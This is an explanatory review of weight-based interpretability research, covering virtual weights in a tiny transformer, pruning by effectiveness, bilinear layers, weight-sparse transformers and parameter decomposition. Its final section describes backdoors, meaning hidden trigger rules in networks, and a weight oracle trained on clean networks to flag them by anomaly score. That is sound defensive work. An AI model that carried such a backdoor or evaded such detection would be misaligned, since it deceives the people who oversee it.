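In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a transformer small enough for more direct measurements. They trained it on English text and code. It has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, with no normalisation to complicate the virtual weights.

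They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and a text can have 1,024 positions, which gives 5,120 possible inputs. The sizes of the matrices follow from these numbers:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output score | 21.0 million |
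| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output score | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to output score, through each of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to feature, through each of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score, in each of four heads | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model's output exactly.

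One of the researchers' examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model can complete by predicting "E" after "IN". No single route through the model ranks "E" first. The direct route from the current token and its position ranks " Mrs" first, attention ranks "ely" first, and the MLP ranks "ATION" first. "E" ranks first overall because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

The token "IN" has its largest direct weight to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A badly learned feature can't be the cause, because both ends of the connection are tokens, whose meanings are known. The researchers see no reason this weight would be large if training had set each virtual weight separately instead of forcing them all through 256 dimensions.

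### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's contribution to the score of every possible next token, and p lists the model's probabilities for those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions, with each one counted in proportion to its token's probability. The variance is useful because it is zero when the weight adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the model's probabilities with and without the weight. It uses the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the probabilities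 are to small changes in the scores.

For a weight w that leads directly to one output token, the formula becomes

½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability of that token. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of about 0.00008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 1,300 times as much. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its target is never a plausible next token when its source is active.

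If a weight leads to a feature, the researchers recalculate the feature's activation without the weight and work out how this would change the output. This method therefore counts the effect of a weight that keeps a feature switched off, which TWERA does not do.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. The loss for each token is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. For a weight that leads directly to an output token, removing it changes the loss by

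log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if that token is correct, otherwise 0)

The first term describes how the other tokens gain or lose probability when this token's score changes. The second adds the direct effect on the correct token. Suppose sw is 1 and the token has a probability of 30%. Without the weight, its probability would be about 14%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when this token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when another does. On average, the weight helps if the token comes next more than 21% of the time. "utions" comes next after "IN" 0% of the time, so the weight can only raise the loss.

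Both scores need data, as ERA and TWERA do, because the weights alone don't show which features are active together or which token comes next. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't show that people never write that combination. The researchers used about 537 million tokens to estimate effectiveness for every weight. Helpfulness is harder to estimate because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. The researchers therefore measured it on a billion tokens for random samples of weights.

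### What the largest weights do

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and all the top tokens are plausible upper-case continuations.

In another part of the same model, a weight's size is a good guide to how much it helps the model. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are very helpful to the model, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

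A third feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. These weights have little effect, and that effect is harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves them down but still leaves harmful weights among the helpful ones, because effectiveness measures only the size of the effect.

Large weights can also mislead because their effects cancel. A feature that activates on newlines in code has its largest positive direct weights from positions in the text, but the position input that arrives through attention almost exactly offsets the direct input. Their sum is nearly constant and reaches only about 30% of what the feature needs to activate, so the direct weights overstate how much the feature depends on position.

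The feature's most effective direct weights are negative ones from whitespace tokens other than the newline. Newlines and other whitespace receive similar input through attention when the surrounding text is code, so attention alone can't distinguish them. The negative weights stop the feature from activating on the other whitespace tokens. The positive weight from the newline token is small, so a diagram of only the largest positive weights would not show how the feature works.

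To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, because there is much more pressure during training to correct a harmful weight that often affects the output than one that rarely does.

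### Removing ineffective weights

If most interference weights are ineffective, removing them should do little damage. The researchers removed the virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they hadn't used for scoring.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 0.0702 |

Guessing at random among 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Removing 70% of the virtual weights therefore loses only about 0.2% of the model's improvement over random guessing, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results at every level. But when the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance fell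 badly.

Effectiveness is closely related to two classic methods for shrinking networks, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. They score a weight by the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. At a minimum of the loss, the average curvature equals the Fisher information.

However, those methods remove parameters that a network stores separately, whereas one can't remove a single virtual weight by editing the original parameters. In the example with three arrows, changing the −0.5 between features 1 and 2 means moving at least one arrow, which also changes other virtual weights. The pruned model is therefore useful for explaining the network but isn't a smaller version of it. Earlier researchers removed about 90% of the parameters of vision models without reducing accuracy, but unlike Turner and colleagues, they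 retrained the remaining weights to compensate.

### Why so many weights remain

Removing 85% of 331 million virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, which is far too many to read for a one-layer model. The researchers' measurements of helpfulness suggest that a better score would not remove more. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the averages were close to zero, but even counting only the statistically significant ones, tens of percent of the weights help.

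Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping only the most helpful 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. That is about 8 million and 45 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. The estimate assumes that the effects of individual weights add up, which may not hold when one removes many at once.

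Pruning by effectiveness already gets down to roughly the density needed to keep 99% of the helpfulness, so the researchers think the main obstacle is the basis, meaning the set of units that the virtual weights connect, rather than the scoring method. A rule that is simple in one basis can require many weights in another. Suppose 100 tokens that end words should each promote 100 tokens that begin words. If the weights connect individual tokens directly, the rule needs 10,000 of them, all helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it needs 201 weights, with 100 into the first unit, one between the two units and 100 out of the second. Deleting weights from the longer description cannot produce the shorter one, whichever scoring method is used.

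Several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too, which also suggests that the basis could improve. But nobody has yet found a basis in which this model needs few weights, so the argument is by elimination. Some of the density could be real, since a model that predicts text has to learn which tokens tend to follow which, and many of these patterns may not group neatly. The model had also seen only about 98 million tokens and was still improving when training stopped, so a fully trained model might have a different proportion of interference weights.

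Researchers can also change how they obtain the connections. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders trained from the start to have few virtual weights between features. Other methods split up the model's parameters directly.

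## Making weights easier to read

Turner and colleagues suspected that their one-layer language model needed millions of virtual weights because those weights connected the wrong units. Researchers have tried to solve this problem in two ways. Some train a new network under constraints that make its weights easier to read, which can reduce performance a little or require a great deal of computing power. Others rewrite a trained network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, though these parts may not match how the network works.

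### Replacing the non-linear function with a product

In many current language models, each hidden neuron in an MLP layer multiplies two weighted sums together, after one of them has passed through a non-linear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study what happens when one leaves out that function. The result is a bilinear layer:

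g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Another matrix then turns g(x) into the layer's output, as in an ordinary MLP.

The layer isn't linear, since doubling x quadruples the output. But every term in its output is a product of two inputs, and a matrix can list all the pairs. If w and v are one hidden neuron's rows of W and V, the neuron computes

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

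and the entry of wvᵀ in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ.

To study an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, one adds up these matrices over all the hidden neurons, each multiplied by its neuron's effect on that direction. The total, Q, is an interaction matrix. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, one can average each entry with its mirror image without changing the output, which makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only stretches or reverses, and the eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. If the eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on have length 1, the output is exactly

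xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector is an input pattern with a separate effect on the output, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of that effect.

Take a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which computes x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix is

(0, 0.5)
(0.5, 0)

The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of −0.5. The output is therefore (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4:

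| x₁ | x₂ | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The neuron responds only if both inputs are present, like a logical AND.

A bilinear layer can also show a connection that expanded weights don't show. Expanded weights were zero for the miniature boundary detector, which computed the absolute difference between the left (L) and right (R) textures. A bilinear neuron with w = v = (1, −1) computes the squared difference, (L − R)². Its interaction matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, so the weights show directly that the neuron compares the two sides.

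### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They calculated an interaction matrix for each class and projected its eigenvectors back to the pixels to view them as pictures, like first-layer filters.

For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly detect features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. For trousers, the top eigenvector detects the gap between the legs. Because of the squaring, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its negative.

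Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are large enough to matter. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Corresponding top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, so they aren't specific to a single run.

The pictures also showed a sign of overfitting. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used these eigenvectors to design a faint pattern from the weights, without running the model. The pattern covers only pixels active in less than 1% of the images, yet adding it to an image often made the model choose the wrong digit. Shuffling the pattern's pixels made it less effective.

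They also tried a puzzle with a known answer. Its designer had trained a classifier to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule from the original network, using the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and the eigenvector with the one large positive eigenvalue looked like the target. They can't apply the method to the original network, so the result supports using bilinear layers in new networks but doesn't help anyone read an ordinary one.

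### Bilinear layers in language models

In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features as the inputs and outputs of a bilinear layer. One output feature promotes words such as "good" after a negation. It activates strongly only when a negation feature is active together with a feature that would otherwise promote words such as "bad". As in the two-input example, the interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 where the feature was active.

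The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 where the feature was active. But this result depends on the autoencoder. In one model, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, even though its reconstruction error hardly changed. Reading the weights of a deep bilinear model therefore still requires good features, which have to be found using data.

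Removing the non-linear function reduces performance only slightly. In a model with about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models. SwiGLU matched the bilinear loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but the two performed almost equally when given the same training time. The researchers also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the non-linear function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function, and the gap was still shrinking.

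The eigenvectors of a matrix have to be perpendicular, and features in superposition aren't, so an eigenvector can still mix several meanings. The exact formula also covers only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, which no longer fit in a matrix, and a transformer also has attention and normalisation between them.

### Training with most weights at zero

A bilinear neuron can still have hundreds of inputs. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to interpret.

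After every training step, their algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The researchers also limited activations, so that about one in four is non-zero.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

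1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream.
2. If a switch is off, fix that node's activation at its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes that are on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method borrows the gradient of a smooth curve.
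4. Count the edges, the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes, in the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

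The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the model. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit from the weights without data for the task.

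A second circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and another compares this average with a threshold. This mechanism should fail on long lists. For example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, which predicted a mistake by the full model on inputs outside the original task.

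The researchers chose these circuits because they seemed simple, and each took about a day to interpret. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, so the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without data for the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits, but the researchers have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

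Researchers have begun to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, the code ended in "return True", after which the model should start a new line. Changing the sparse model's signal to the one for "while True" made the dense model more likely to add a colon instead, though this effect was weaker.

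### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that does a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with three simple English tasks. As in the original experiment, sparse models had smaller circuits on the two tasks about pronouns. On a task about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was less.

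Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The normal pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the method finds real behaviour more easily, but it can also produce behaviour that the model never had.

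Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name in a sentence. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and the circuit works only because the remaining channels are nearly inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One is positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit, so a label based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model.

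The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by finding the first person's gender, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on these sentences, apparently because they had learned the second rule.

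Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes can then produce an effect that needs many nodes in the full model. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisors improved the circuits' performance on same-gender sentences in a large model but worsened it in a smaller one.

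Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues' circuits may therefore be more accurate than Drori's. Drori stresses that the results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. Pruned circuits can still suggest explanations, but these need tests on the full model, like the one with long lists.

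### Explaining one weight at a time

One can avoid the problems of pruning by removing a single weight and leaving the rest of the model intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for the weights of MLP layers. Their method tries to describe when a weight matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at every token in a collection of text.
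2. Take the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask a language model to write up to 100 short Python functions that pick out such tokens. One might return "true" at the words "import" and "from", for example.
4. Score each function and keep the best.

To score a function, they restore the weight only at the tokens where the function returns "true". Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0000, and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. If restoring the weight at the chosen tokens brings the loss down to 2.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. A function passes if restoring the weight at its chosen tokens recovers at least 75% of the effect and restoring it only at the other tokens recovers at most 25%. It also has to return "true" for no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise it could pass by selecting almost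 everything.

If a language model writes 100 functions, one may fit the text by luck. The researchers therefore tested the best function on new text, and also ran a stricter test on ten separate samples. A weight passed the stricter test only if its average score was reliably high. The four models tested were a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

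| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are based on a sample of non-zero weights. The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Without testing on new text, the dense model would seem more than half as interpretable as the sparse one, but only about a sixth as many of its weights pass the strict test as in the sparse model.

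Weights with large effects were easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strict test. Dense models have very few such weights, which partly explains their low scores, but sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. Changing the language model that writes the functions moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points. The four models stayed in the same order, so their ranking is much more reliable than any single percentage.

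This method adds detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, but its nine non-zero input weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits.

Most of the functions check only one token or its neighbours. They can't easily express meaning, or conditions such as being inside an open string, so some of the weights that failed may have simple explanations that the method can't express. A successful function also only partly explains a weight, because it predicts when the weight matters but not what the weight contributes.

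### Splitting trained weights into components

With almost no individual weights in Pythia-70m passing the strict test, researchers who want to read an ordinary dense model probably need different units. Parameter decomposition looks for these units in the weights themselves. It writes all of a network's parameters, θ, as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and tries to find components such that only a few matter for any given input.

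The arrangement of three features in two dimensions shows why this could help. The matrix that writes the features has one column for each:

(1, −1/2, −1/2)
(0, √3/2, −√3/2)

SVD can split this matrix into at most two parts because the matrix has only two rows, so it can't give each of the three features its own part. But the matrix is also the sum of three matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere. These are natural components because each applies to a different feature. If only the second feature is active, only the second matrix affects the result.

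Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which searches for such components automatically. It trains them to reduce three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the average squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original network's output and the output using only the few most important components for that input. The method estimates importance from gradients.
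- **Simplicity:** the sum of σᵖ over the singular values σ of each active component's matrices, with p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, a matrix with one singular value of 1 costs 1, but one with two singular values of 0.5 costs about 1.41. The loss therefore favours components that consist of few rank-one parts and use few layers.

All three losses are necessary. Without the simplicity loss, for example, the whole network could be a single component, which would be perfectly faithful and would never need any others.

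The researchers tested the method on small networks whose correct components they knew. In one with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components' columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the correct ones, although they were about 6% too short. Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so several functions shared each neuron. The method found a component for each function, even in a version that spread the neurons over two layers, but some components also contained part of a second function.

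However, the method was sensitive to its settings, and each component is as large as the whole network, so a decomposition into 10,000 components would need 10,000 times the original model's memory. Local loss landscape decomposition, another approach from 2025, also splits parameters into learned components, but looks for sparsely active circuits in how the loss changes around the trained weights.

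### Removing components at random

Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) reduced the cost. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe how it splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v reads a direction from the matrix's input, and the matching u writes a direction to its output. SVD has the same form, but here there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Each subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix is described by 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The drawback is that a mechanism that uses several matrices now appears as several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards.

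The stochastic method also tests importance differently, by training a second network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the model's output stays the same. A lower g lets the test remove more of the subcomponent, from nothing when g is 1 up to all of it when g is 0.

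This test detects subcomponents that cancel. Suppose two of them add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the unnecessary parts at once would wrongly classify them as unnecessary. But if they are scaled by random numbers, say 0.3 and 0.9, they contribute 1.5 and −4.5, and the output changes by −3. In a comment on Drori's post, a parameter-decomposition researcher suggested that pruned circuits may fail for the same reason, because pruning can select nodes whose effects cancel. The researcher recommended random or adversarial removal for pruning too.

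### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random tests can miss rare combinations of removals that do a lot of damage. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduce, searches for these combinations by adjusting the removals to change the output as much as possible. Its loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output after random removals |
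| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output after removals chosen to do damage |
| Importance minimality | Needing many subcomponents for the same token |
| Frequency minimality | Needing the same subcomponent for many tokens |
| Delta | The difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights |

The frequency term, which is also new, helps separate unrelated computations that happen to fit in one rank-one subcomponent. If a subcomponent is fully important at n tokens in a batch, the term is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). Ignoring the constant factor, the term is about 25.4 for one subcomponent needed at eight tokens, but totals about 18.6 for two subcomponents that are each needed at four of those tokens. The importance term is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour the split.

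The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which an average of 205, or about 2%, were needed at each token.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
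| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Running only the subcomponents that the method identifies as important gives a model about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. This loses substantial detail, though a previous study recovered only 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder.

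The decomposition withstands weak adversaries but not strong ones. After an adversary had searched for damaging removals for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, and the output had little in common with the original. The researchers don't consider complete robustness desirable, and a strong enough adversary could probably break even a correct decomposition by adding up many small, accidental effects. But this leaves no clear standard for how robust a decomposition should be.

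The comparison with transcoders is also mixed. With all four MLP layers replaced, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to imitate each layer. When both used the same training goals, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, though its performance depended less on whether the test matched the training. Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder features.

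VPD has an advantage in attention layers, which transcoders for MLP layers leave out. Its subcomponents often span several heads, so it can find a computation that no single head performs. For example, a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" combines with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. The researchers also used what they learned from the subcomponents to manually change how the model predicts emotions. They present this as a proof of concept. Still, an edit that has the expected effect is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong account of the weights would probably lead to the wrong edit.

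*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to much larger models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3-8B has over 100 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. Training used two billion tokens and up to 36,864 components, with an average of 32 active. The method is therefore no longer limited to models built for the experiment. However, larger models make it harder to check whether components can be removed in any combination, because each added component doubles the number of combinations.

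## Programs that read weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method explains single weights automatically, but it still requires running the network on text. A more ambitious approach is to give all the weights to another program, which returns a number or a description without anyone inspecting a picture. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't train a model to do this, since the weights and the architecture fully determine what a network does. Such programs can predict a network's accuracy and detect some unusual weights, but there is little evidence that they can explain how an unfamiliar trained network works.

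### Predicting accuracy from summary statistics

The simplest programs reduce the weights to summary statistics, such as their average and spread in each layer. Researchers train many networks, measure their accuracy, and fit a model that predicts the accuracy from the statistics. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that Unterthiner and colleagues did this in 2020 with an R² of at least 0.98, which means the predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variance in accuracy. If the accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the typical error would be at most about 1.4 points.

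The tool WeightWatcher uses the spectra, or singular values, of weight matrices. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that it predicts trends in how well networks generalise without any training or test data.

But predicting a network's accuracy well doesn't identify the algorithm it computes. Suppose an image classifier with ten classes is 95% accurate, and each row of its last weight matrix is moved down one place, along with its bias, with the bottom row going to the top. The average, spread and singular values of every layer stay the same, so a predictor based on them would still predict 95%. But the network now gives every image the label after the one it gave before. Its accuracy is at most 5%, because it can be right only on images it used to get wrong. The predictor works on ordinary networks because normal training doesn't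 produce networks like this one.

The high R² also came from a narrow population of small networks, and Kabra and colleagues say it is unverified whether weights are as informative in large language models. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews later methods. Predictors that treat the weights as a list of numbers often fail on other architectures. Reordering a network's neurons also changes the list without changing the function the network computes, so newer predictors use a graph that doesn't depend on the order, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Others feed the network chosen inputs and summarise its responses, which works across architectures but no longer involves reading the weights.

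Researchers have used such methods to search collections of models and to predict the accuracy of undocumented models from Hugging Face, a site where people share them. However, Han and colleagues report that transfer between architectures is still difficult and that most methods depend on large collections of trained networks.

### Teaching a language model to read a matrix

Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to take weights as input and produce descriptions instead of a single number. The weights came from tiny transformers with one layer, an eight-dimensional residual stream and about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. A learned projection turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the language model can process like a token, and adds a marker showing which matrix the row came from.

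They first trained the model to simulate a target, which means predicting its output on a given input. The training had four stages:

1. Find the largest entry of Wh, where W is a random matrix and h a random vector.
2. Calculate every entry of Wh.
3. Calculate the query, key and value vectors of an attention layer from random weights.
4. Repeat the calculations with the weights of real trained transformers, using a new one each time so that the model can't memorise them.

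In the first stage, accuracy stayed at chance (about 10%) for 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. But the model couldn't learn to chain several multiplications. When it had to simulate a whole MLP layer at once, its accuracy got stuck at 45%. An MLP layer adds its output to h, and a classifier that looks only at h scores 45.1%. The model had therefore found a way to score 45% without reading the MLP weights.

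The researchers solved this by running the language model five times for each run of the target, once for each of five matrix multiplications. Ordinary code handled the rest, including the normalisation, the non-linear function and the attention layer's output matrix. With this help, the language model predicted the outputs of new transformers with 99.0% accuracy.

This result shows that a language model can learn to use weights as input. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary code could also have done the multiplications. Even a perfect simulation would only give the output for a chosen input, which anyone can get by running the network.

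### Looking for backdoors

A description would be more useful for finding something that ordinary tests miss, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. Earlier detectors based on weight statistics needed examples of networks with backdoors, so they might miss new kinds of backdoor.

Kabra and colleagues therefore trained a "weight oracle" only on networks without backdoors. Many of these roughly 4,400 networks had deliberate but harmless faults, such as enlarged attention weights or dead neurons. The oracle learned to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it had dead neurons or how large its value and output matrices were. They then combined its answers to 13 questions into an anomaly score and tested the score on networks with backdoors.

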